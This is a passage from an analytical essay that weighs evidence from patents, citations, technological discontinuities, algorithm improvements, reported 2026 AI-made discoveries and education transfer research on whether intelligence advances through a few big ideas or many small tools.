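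$$S(q) = q \cdot q^{-1/a} = q^{\,1-1/a}$$

| Tail index a | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 73% | 53% | 39% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 22% | 5% | 1% |

The first row (a = 1.16) is the 80/20 rule, in which the top fifth of items holds 80% of the total. Hanson's claim is false in that row and true in the other two, so knowing that tools follow a power law is not enough to tell whether the claim is true.

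When a is 1 or less, the formula fails because the average is infinite. The more items one collects, the higher their average climbs, because larger and larger items turn up. In a large collection with a = 0.7, the biggest item holds on average at least 30% of the total, however many items there are.

Intelligence could be complex even if the top 1% of tools account for a high share of progress, because the top 1% of 100,000 tools is 1,000 tools. The view that intelligence consists of about ten big pieces requires a much more uneven distribution than the view that some tools matter far more than others.

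### Citations

Hanson told AI Impacts that citations are one of the most concrete measures of lumpiness, and that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of all citations. In a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he predicted that recent machine learning would prove about as lumpy as other fields. He thought the data should already show any increase in lumpiness, even if it had begun only in the previous five years.

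His prediction relies on a regularity that Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) reported across several disciplines in *Universality of citation distributions*. They divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so a paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 10 scores the same as one with 6 in a field that averages 2. After this rescaling, the citation distributions for different fields coincided, as did those for different years.

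*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) repeated the exercise with 184 fields instead of 14, counting ten years of citations for about 750,000 articles from 1999. An article needed 2.36 times its field's average to be in the top 10% of all articles, so they checked what share of each field's articles reached that score. If every field had the same curve, about 13 fields would have fallen below 9% or above 11% by chance, but 55 did. The share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. Fields that stood out in 1999 tended to stand out in 1994 as well, so the differences between fields were not just noise. Much of the difference came from articles that were never cited. Without those, 23 of 176 fields were outside the range, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

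The regularity therefore holds, but only approximately. A twofold difference between the most extreme fields is not large, and Hanson could accept it. But the share of articles with more than 2.36 times the average number of citations is a poor guide to the few most-cited articles, which matter most for lumpiness. The fields also differed much more when Waltman and colleagues counted only three years of citations, so an unusual citation curve for the last few years of machine learning papers would be hard to interpret.

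A more basic objection is that citations track only how results rank, not how much they are worth. Suppose the best result in one field is worth a hundred times as much as the second best, while in another field it is worth only slightly more. If researchers in both fields cite the best result twice as often as the second, the two citation curves will look the same. Testing whether this happens requires a separate measure of value, which patents have because some of them earn money.

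### The value of inventions

Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, estimated the tail index of patents by citations and by financial returns. The citation data covered large sets of European and American patents and a small set on medical scanners. The data on returns were what Dutch and British owners said their patents were worth, and Harvard University's licence income. The index was between 3 and 5 for citations but about 0.7 for returns. By the formula above, the top 1% of patents would get between 2.5% and 5% of the citations. The formula gives no such figure for returns, because a is below 1 and a single invention can earn more than thousands of others combined.

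The two estimates come from different patents, so some of the gap may be due to differences between the samples. But the gap is very wide, as one would expect if citations hide how unequal advances are. The patent data Hanson suggested looking at therefore count against his view.

Other studies also find that value is concentrated. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight sets of data on inventions by firms and universities. The top 10% of inventions produced between 48% and 93% of the returns. If returns follow a Pareto distribution, this implies a tail index between 1.47 and 1.03. The top 1% share would then be the square of the top 10% share, or between 23% and 86%. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* summarises earlier estimates by the economist Ariel Pakes, in which the top 10% of patents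 held 69% of the total value in France, 56% in Britain and 47% in Germany. The bottom half held 2%, 3% and 7% respectively.

These figures conflict with Hanson's claim, in a 2018 post, that the literature clearly finds most of the value of innovation in many small innovations. He could reply that the samples omit improvements that nobody patents or licenses, such as a factory's adjustments to its own machines. Such improvements are probably small and very numerous. He could also say that income is a poor measure of contribution, since the firm that finally makes a product work may collect the income from a market that dozens of earlier ideas made possible. Both replies are reasonable, but they also mean that the patent data can't support his view.

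Scherer and Harhoff also found that returns were so uneven that even an investor with a large number of projects could not eliminate the risk. This is hard to reconcile with the view that progress comes from many small tools. If each invention contributed only a little, good and bad luck would cancel out across a large enough portfolio.

The length of the tail is less certain. Silverberg and Verspagen note that their distributions mostly resemble a lognormal, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve. A lognormal can be very unequal, but its average is always finite. But they argue that the largest inventions are too common to fit a lognormal. If the tail is fatter, an advance much bigger than any before it would be less surprising.

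### Sudden jumps in technology

A very valuable invention may improve and spread over decades rather than arrive as a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps directly and measured them in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

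A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust, with those 14 coming from ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
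| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
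| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and on average these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend. The researchers had picked trends that they expected to contain jumps, so they treat their rates as loose upper bounds. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the rate to 8%. These findings are the best evidence for Hanson's view outside computing, because most of the progress came in other ways even in trends chosen for their jumps.

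Large jumps do happen, though, and several have an explanation that could apply to AI. Katja Grace (2020) examines the ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete for the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they could, in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so gradual progress produced a sudden jump in the record. A reader of Hanson's 2018 post made the same point about the atomic bomb. Many of the improvements behind it added nothing to a weapon's yield by themselves, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Hanson's argument that a big idea needs many small complementary ones therefore doesn't guarantee smooth progress, because the need for complements can cause a jump if the system does nothing useful until the last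 part is in place.

Other jumps mattered less than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and was eventually used to lay cable. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The telegraph failed after about a month.

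Some of these events followed discoveries in basic science, which is the route that believers in a general theory of intelligence expect. Nuclear weapons released a kind of energy that physicists had only recently learned to use. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards, so the new class of materials sped up later progress as well as raising the record. But Grace doubts that basic science is especially likely to cause jumps. She estimates that the 20th century had about 70 discoveries of comparable importance, so a few were bound to appear on any such list. Penicillin was another of these discoveries, but AI Impacts found that when it arrived, American deaths from syphilis showed no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

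Two of the trends come from AI. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded much of the field to adopt such networks, did not produce a jump that large either. AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare AlexNet with, so that finding is weak. It still suggests that a method can change a field without an extraordinary score when it first appears.

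### Algorithms in computer science

The two main surveys of algorithms seem to contradict each other. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records for logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulation, planning problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware. Progress was mostly incremental and looked fairly smooth from year to year. For example, chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, roughly half of it from better hardware. A player with a 200-point Elo lead wins about three-quarters of the points in a match.

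Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found "large, but infrequent improvements". They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to sort algorithms into 113 families, each solving a single problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an advance only if it changed how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input. On average, a family had 1.44 such advances after its first algorithm.

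One family of algorithms finds the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list. For a list of n numbers, the first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps. Within two years, one new method took about n² steps and another about n log n, and in 1982 a method by Kadane took about n. For a list of a million numbers, n³ is 10¹⁸ steps, which would take more than 30 years at a billion steps a second. Kadane's method needs about a million steps, which would take a thousandth of a second. Nobody can improve on this rate of growth, because any method must look at every number at least once.

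The families differ enormously. In 14% of them, speed rose by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because someone replaced a method whose steps grew exponentially. Just under half improved little or not at all. The picture also depends on the size of the problem:

| Size of input | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
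| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

Much of the disagreement with Grace comes from what each study measured. Grace measured the performance of whole programs on test problems, and such programs have many parts that people keep improving. Sherry and Thompson studied single ideas and calculated their effect in the worst case. Although Grace found that programs for solving logic problems got 5–15% faster each year overall, the gains on particular problems varied widely.

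A jump in the performance of one family of algorithms usually doesn't carry over to others. If a program divides its running time equally among 100 routines, making one of them instantaneous saves only 1% of the time. So very lumpy progress in narrow tools can add up to the smooth overall progress that Hanson expects. Overall progress won't be smooth if one routine takes up most of the running time. In training a neural network, for example, the computer spends most of its time multiplying matrices (grids of numbers).

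In the Overcoming Bias post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Hanson suggested another reason why progress might be smooth. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, most of which researchers cannot explore until computers get faster. Steady progress in hardware would then let researchers explore these ideas at a steady pace. If he is right, progress is smooth because of the supply of computing power, not the nature of the ideas, and a sudden increase in computing power could let researchers explore many of them at once.

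Large advances in theory often have little immediate use. In 2022, six computer scientists found a way to calculate the maximum flow through a network, such as the number of trucks that a road system can carry, in little more time than it takes to write the network down. The gain appears only for networks far larger than real ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Achieve ‘Absurdly Fast’ Algorithm for Network Flow* (2022). A more extreme case is a 2019 method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, which Henry (2025) estimates becomes worthwhile only when the numbers have about 1729¹² (7 × 10³⁸) binary digits.

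Such cases are not typical. For 65% of the algorithm families they studied, Sherry and Thompson worked out how many steps the first and last algorithms take, including the constant multipliers that theorists usually drop. Including the constants barely changed the improvement. Matrix multiplication is an exception. The fastest methods discovered since 1990 have such large constants that Sherry and Thompson know of no working program that uses them.

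For many problems, the large advances are over. *Algorithm Improvement*, the abstract of a keynote talk on the same kind of data, reports that nearly two-thirds of the problems already have algorithms whose number of steps grows as slowly with input size as is mathematically possible. Nobody will find another n³-to-n improvement for these problems, though programmers can still reduce the constants or settle for approximate answers.

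### Discoveries made by AI in 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to make discoveries of this kind themselves. In August, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which compares trends before and after January 2026 to assess whether these systems had raised the overall rate of discovery. The clearest change was in finding security flaws in software. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the Web's traffic, had 6 reported flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, at least 18 of them found by AI. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though that was harder to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, a server for research papers, had roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. In June, Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found that arXiv papers did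 not seem to contain more theorems, tables or figures than before.

METR saw no clear change in how quickly algorithms were becoming more efficient. It followed seven records, two of which included contributions from AI. The chess program Stockfish had gained about 50 Elo points a year from software alone since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. Four yearly versions of Gurobi, a program for planning problems, had made it only about 1.4 times as fast in total, although Grace had reported in 2013 that some programs of this type doubled in speed every year. METR warned that companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. The most obvious candidates are algorithms that make training language models more efficient.

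The record for matrix multiplication, one of the seven, changed completely within months. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.81, and by 1990 others had reduced it to 2.376. The six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to about 2.371. *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Kasanmascheff) reports that in October 2026 an internal OpenAI model found methods that bring the exponent arbitrarily close to 2.25. In November the company published a proof that no method can go lower.

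That single step was about 50 times as large as the six before it combined. By AI Impacts' method, it equaled some 700 years of progress at the rate since 2010, but only about 15 years at the average rate since 1969. The result depends heavily on the choice of trend, which is a reason for caution about all figures of this kind.

For now the step has no practical effect. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian report on the November paper, notes that the result offers no faster program and won't speed up graphics processors. It does limit future jumps, because it rules out bringing the exponent down to 2, as theorists had long hoped to do.

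People may not be able to judge how important such a discovery is when it appears. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that the same paper contained a result on a different problem, which outside researchers noticed only afterwards. The result shows that, for circuits of simple logic gates, the number of steps needed to check a list for repeated items grows faster than the list. Researchers had been trying to prove a limit of this kind since the early 1970s. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir thought this result might matter more than the one on matrices.

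The Fourier transform, which engineers use to analyse signals in audio, imaging and communications, is a good example of how theory and use can differ. Computing it directly for n data points takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. On 6 October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need slightly fewer than n log n steps, both for the transform and for multiplying n-digit whole numbers. Most experts had believed that n log n was the limit for multiplication. In November OpenAI proved that the transform takes about n√(log n) steps in the standard model of such calculations, and that no method in that model can do better. According to Andreas Maier's article *The FFT Is Not Optimal*, a computer has checked the proof.

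For a signal with n = 2²⁰ (about a million) samples, log₂ n is 20 and √(log₂ n) is about 4.5.

| Method | Steps, ignoring constants | Gain over the method before |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation, n² | 1.1 trillion | |
| Fast Fourier transform, n log n | 21 million | About 52,000 times |
| 2026 method, n√(log n) | 4.7 million | About 4.5 times |

If each step of the new method takes more than 4.5 times as long as a step of the old one, the new method is slower at this size. Even in theory, a tenfold speedup would require log n to be 100, and no computer could store a signal that long. The 2026 result overturned a belief that theorists had held for decades, but the 1965 advance was more than 10,000 times as large in practice.

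Minimum spanning trees are a similar case. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that always finds one in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices. According to Aaronson's blog, they credited an AI model with the main ideas. The problem had been open for decades, but there was little left to gain in practice, because a method Bernard Chazelle published in 2000 was already within a factor of five of this ideal for any network anyone could store.

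Some of the year's advances came from people rather than AI. ERR Novaator's *Teadlased leidsid kiireima võimaliku viisi maakaardi värvimiseks* describes how a team from Japan, Denmark, Canada and Slovenia found the fastest possible way to colour a map with four colours so that no neighbours match. For a map with n regions, a method from 1997 took about n² steps, and theirs takes about n. This large improvement came more from organising the data better, with tables of small cases computed in advance, than from new mathematics.

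The discovery with the widest reach is a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, which OpenAI published on 26 October 2026 together with a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. The hypothesis holds that the number of steps needed to solve it must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers in fields from databases to computational biology had built on the hypothesis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a computer has checked a slightly weaker version of the result, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

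Unlike Kadane's method, this algorithm also speeds up many problems outside its own family. Theorists had shown years earlier that a faster method for 3-SAT would carry over to other problems, such as colouring networks or finding large groups in them whose members are all connected. In theory, it therefore resembles the general advance that Hanson thinks is rare, but it may not in practice, because a running time that grows more slowly than exponentially can still become far too long. A method that takes 2^(n/log n) steps for n variables would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 1,000 variables. Programs built from many smaller tricks already solve large industrial problems of this kind, because those problems are rarely as hard as the worst case.

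## What education research shows about general skills

Schools are a good place to test Hanson's view, because a teacher who could train a few general skills, such as reasoning or memory, would improve a pupil's work in nearly every subject. Psychologists use "transfer" to mean the effect of learning one task on performance in another. Transfer is near when the tasks are closely related, like algebra and geometry, and far when they are loosely related, like algebra and Chinese.

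### Latin, geometry and the trained mind

Many 19th-century educators believed in formal discipline, the doctrine that studying hard subjects strengthens the mind in general. Textbooks claimed that arithmetic taught habits of attention and that Latin trained perception and generalisation. On this view, pupils benefited from studying Latin even if they later forgot all of it.

The psychologist William James cast early doubt on the doctrine in 1890, when he reported that learning *Paradise Lost* by heart had not made him any better at memorising French poetry. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested the doctrine more systematically in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They measured how well people did a task, trained them on a different one until they had clearly improved at it, and then retested them on the first.

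In one experiment by Thorndike and Woodworth, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They got much better, but the improvement was smaller when the shapes changed. Their skill was uneven even within the range they had practised. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but 3.1 for areas of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth found more gaps like this than they could attribute to chance, though any single gap could be luck, since there were only ten guesses at each size.

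In other experiments, people searched printed pages for particular kinds of word. One subject practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, which cut the time for a set amount of text from 617 seconds to 431 and halved the errors. The same person then marked other parts of speech only 4% faster than before the training, and made 50 errors instead of 15. Even small gains like this may not be due to the training at all. Eight people who took three of the tests twice, with no practice in between, were 5% to 14% faster the second time, though they missed more words.

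Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only where two tasks have "identical elements". People who had practised finding words that contained both e and s gained the most accuracy on the pairs s–p and e–r, which each include one of the practised letters. The two psychologists admitted that their experiments were rough, with few subjects and pages of unequal difficulty, but later work on memory gave a similar result. In 1911 Sleight had groups of schoolgirls spend six weeks memorising poetry, tables or the gist of prose. Repeating the ten memory tests raised scores by 52 points on average, and the six weeks of training added only 5 to 10 points more.

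The theory of identical elements does not specify how large an element can be. Thorndike himself counted general principles and ideas about method as elements, and a 1908 experiment by Charles Judd and a colleague suggests that a principle can carry over to a new situation. They taught one group of boys how light bends when it passes between water and air, then had all the boys try to hit a target under 12 inches of water. Both groups learned equally slowly. When the target was only 4 inches down, the boys who knew the theory soon did far better than the others. They had still needed practice, but knowing the principle helped them adapt what they had practised to the new depth. The general-theory view predicts this kind of benefit, although the new situation was very similar to the old one.

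Whole school subjects are harder to compare, because pupils are not assigned to them at random. The Harvard Crimson's *Classics Coming Back Declares Prof Greene* (October 1924) described an analysis of 10,000 college entrance papers, in which students who had taken Latin or Greek did better in all their subjects. The ablest pupils were the ones who took Latin, so this could easily be true even if Latin had not trained anyone's mind.

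Thorndike's *Mental Discipline in High School Studies*, published the same year, avoided this problem by measuring improvement. Pupils took an intelligence test at the beginning and end of a school year, and Thorndike compared the gains of those whose courses differed in only one subject. A second round, in 1925–26, added 5,000 pupils. Over the two rounds, the estimated extra gain was 2.99 points for algebra, geometry and trigonometry, 0.79 for Latin and French, and 0.83 for physical training. Pupils' ability at the start mattered much more than any choice of subject. According to Time's *Big Chief's GG*, Thorndike's findings led schools to drop Latin and Greek sooner.

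Thorndike's results were a good reason to stop justifying Latin as mental exercise. But he had compared subjects only with one another. If every subject trained the mind equally well, none would stand out, and his results would have been much the same.

### Chess, music and working memory

Modern versions of formal discipline include the claims that chess, music lessons or "brain training" will make children cleverer. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and equals 15 points on an IQ test.) Chess may have made them cleverer, or clever people may be more likely to take up chess and stick with it.

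Experiments can separate these explanations if they have the right control group. A passive control group simply carries on as usual. An active control group spends the same time on some other new activity, so its members share the excitement of doing something new and the expectation that it will help them. Sala and Gobet pooled the experiments on children and young adolescents, and found that the choice of control group made nearly all the difference. The effects in this table are in standard deviations:

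| Training and what it was meant to improve | Against passive groups | Against active groups |
|---|---|---|
| Music: thinking skills and schoolwork | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory: thinking skills and schoolwork | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory: other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a short time and use it. Training it clearly helped with other memory tasks, even compared with active control groups. The two effects on broader skills were so small that they could well be zero. The overall effect for chess was larger, at 0.34, but only one experiment in Sala and Gobet's analysis had an active control group, and it found an effect of 0.10. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* also stresses the lack of active control groups.

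Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reached much the same conclusion about working memory training from 87 studies. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports their finding that training improved performance by about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or very similar ones, and by about 0.3 on other measures of working memory. The average effect on reasoning, reading comprehension and arithmetic was below 0.1. The benefit shrank as tasks became less like the trained ones, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected.

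Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 such analyses, covering nearly 22,000 people and adding video games and exercise games to the list. The average far transfer was 0.12 before any corrections. It fell to 0.00 when they counted only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They found no more difference between kinds of training than chance would produce.

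Some researchers disagree. Gobet and Sala were partly replying to a 2019 article by 48 researchers who remained optimistic about cognitive training, and positive results keep appearing. In 2026 *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* reported gains in self-control and uneven gains in mathematics. But a single positive study can't outweigh hundreds of earlier comparisons, because about one test in twenty will look positive by chance even when the training does nothing.

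A better reply from Hanson's opponents is that the training in these studies was often brief, sometimes no more than 10 or 12 hours, and that a general ability might exist without being easy to train. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Sala and Gobet themselves hold that general ability helps people become good at chess. The experiments are evidence against a general skill that practice can readily improve, but they provide much less evidence about whether people differ in some general ability they already have.

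### Arithmetic in Indian markets

Arithmetic should transfer between settings more readily than most skills, because its rules are the same everywhere. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), with more than 1,400 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also went to school.

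The researchers sent undercover buyers to test the children. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then hand over a 200-rupee note. The child had to multiply twice, add the results to get 37 rupees, and subtract that from 200 to find the change. In Kolkata, at least 95% of the 201 children got each sale right by their second try, mostly in their heads. Yet only 54% of them could do written two-digit subtraction, and only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit.

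Schoolchildren with no experience of selling had the opposite problem. In Delhi, 56% of them managed the written division, compared with 15% of the working children. But when Banerjee and colleagues set up a pretend market, only about 60% of the schoolchildren could work out what a customer owed, even with pen and paper and no time limit. The researchers also gave both groups a word problem, designed to be familiar to everyone, about a boy who goes shopping with 200 rupees. Without pen and paper, 36% of the working children solved it at the first attempt, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren.

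Incentives and stress did not explain the results. Paying working children for correct answers made no detectable difference, and neither did offering schoolchildren prizes. Encouragement made the working children less stressed but no more accurate. However, the groups used different methods. Many working children turned 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43, while some schoolchildren worked out 24 × 8 by writing 24 eight times and adding.

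The paper's title is a little too strong, however. The market sales didn't involve division, so failing at division is not really a failure to transfer. A later experiment provides a fairer comparison. The researchers asked working children to add and multiply the same numbers aloud, either as bare sums or as part of a concrete situation. The children got 64% of the bare sums right and 72% of the problems set in a situation, a real but modest gap. Skills also carried over within the market. When the researchers posed imaginary sales, 96% of the working children in Delhi were right about their own goods at the usual price, 88% at a new price, and 61% when the sale involved two items sold in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight.

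The children were also not randomly assigned to work, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A further check is to compare the working children with each other. Those still at school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the shopping story.

The market shortcuts and the methods that schools teach both rely on one short rule, place value, which says that each place in a number is worth ten times the place to its right. Children could use this rule fluently in one setting without recognising it in the other. This matters for the general-theory view because it shows that a general law can explain performance on many tasks even when people have learned each task separately.

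### What a year of school adds

The strongest evidence for a broad effect of education comes from schooling itself, which lasts far longer than any brain-training course. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people. An additional year of education raised IQ scores by roughly one to five points. The estimate depended on the kind of study, as *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* sets out:

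- Some studies compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are nearly the same age but have had a different number of years in class. The gain was 5.23 points.
- Others looked at places where a government had made pupils stay at school longer. The gain was 2.06 points.
- Others followed people who took an extra year of higher education, adjusting for earlier test scores. The gain was 1.20 points.

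The last figure is the least secure. An early test measures ability imperfectly, so adjusting for its score leaves some differences that existed before university, and some of these can be mistaken for an effect of university. Studies of school reforms avoid this problem. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. One study of over 100,000 men, tested when they entered military service, estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year. Genetic evidence also supports a gain from education. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used inherited differences linked to education and estimated the gain at about 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year.

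So schooling raises scores on tests that few teachers set out to prepare pupils for. It could be improving one general ability, or many separate skills that an IQ test adds together. A pupil who learns more words, for example, will score higher on a vocabulary section and therefore on the whole test, without reasoning any better. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling might have broader effects by giving pupils better strategies, or by making them use their memory and reasoning regularly while these are still developing.

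Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to distinguish between the two possibilities. They used data from 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at about age 11, and who took ten varied tests at about 70. They compared three statistical models, all of which allowed for ability at 11. In the first, education affected the ten scores only through the general factor, the single dimension that represents what the tests have in common. In the second, education also affected some tests directly. In the third, it had only direct effects on particular tests.

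All three models fitted the data well, but the one with only direct effects fitted best. Education was directly linked to seven of the ten test scores, most strongly to memory for a story. The other three tests all involved holding numbers, letters or positions in mind, which is close to what working-memory courses try to train. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who proposed the general factor, had already written in the 1920s that education mainly affects specific abilities.

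The margin depends on the method, though. Ritchie and colleagues compared models using a standard score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra assumptions. In their main analysis, the gap between the purely specific model and the mixed one was 9.9 points, or odds of about 140 to 1. When they adjusted for childhood ability in a different way, the gap was 1.8 points, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. Also, nobody had assigned these people to longer or shorter schooling, so the study favours the many-tools view but doesn't settle the matter.

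Some specific skills are useful in many fields. Someone who can read can learn law, cookery or chemistry from books, and someone who can calculate can use that skill in all three. Literacy and numeracy are about as close as education has come to a mother lode. Hanson can count them among the few very large tools in his account, but they show that a skill can improve performance on a great many tasks without raising general ability. They also have to be combined with knowledge of the subject, since someone who can read a chemistry book still has to learn the chemistry.

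### The search for a breakthrough in teaching

Education researchers have also looked for a teaching method that is far better than the rest, and the best-known candidate is individual tutoring. In *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that the average tutored pupil scored two standard deviations (sigmas) above the average pupil in an ordinary class, which is better than about 98% of that class. Bloom challenged researchers to find a way of teaching whole classes that worked as well.

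Bloom's figure came mainly from experiments by two of his doctoral students, which lasted only a few weeks and tested pupils on material they had just studied. The tutored pupils also took regular quizzes and had extra help until they had mastered each unit, which alone raised results in ordinary classes by about one standard deviation. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) pooled 96 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil past about 64% of the comparison group. That is large by the standards of education, but less than a fifth of what Bloom reported.

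Most new programmes achieve far less. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 large randomised trials commissioned by one British and one American organisation, with about 1.2 million pupils. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class past about 2% of the others. Many of the trials were too imprecise to show whether a programme was useful.

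An average can't rule out a rare large success, but if teaching methods were as unequal in value as patents, a few of these trials ought to have produced spectacular results. The lack of such results supports Hanson's claim to AI Impacts that education has produced few very large advances. But the trials measure only what a new programme adds, because pupils in the comparison group are also at school and already benefit from books, lessons and everything else that earlier generations worked out.

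AI tutors have revived hopes of reaching Bloom's two sigma. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, ran a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student studied one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class with plenty of discussion and problem-solving. The students learned 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations more from the tutor, and typically in less time. That is a remarkable gain over such a strong alternative. But the trial covered two lessons, and the students were tested straight afterwards on the same material, as in the experiments behind Bloom's figure. The trial did not measure whether they became better at anything else.

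Even a perfect record of education trials could not settle the whole dispute, because teachers can only add to the brains that pupils already have. Evolution determined the basic way those brains learn. If that way of learning rests on a few general principles, every pupil in every trial already benefits from them, so comparing groups of pupils will not reveal them. AI developers can redesign the learner itself by changing its architecture or training method before it has learned anything. None of the 141 trials tested anything comparable to a change that let a system learn every subject twice as fast.

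## How much single changes of method have mattered in AI

AI researchers can make comparisons of this kind by training two language models of different design on the same text and measuring each model's loss, which is its error in predicting text it was not trained on. Hanson wanted studies that vary architecture and detailed work separately, to see which makes the difference. In 2025 a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study close to that.

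### Compute-equivalent gain

A fall in loss is hard to interpret, so researchers convert it into compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 20, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. More generally, if the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old one at compute C, the gain is f(C). The gain is a function of C because a new method may help large models more than small ones.

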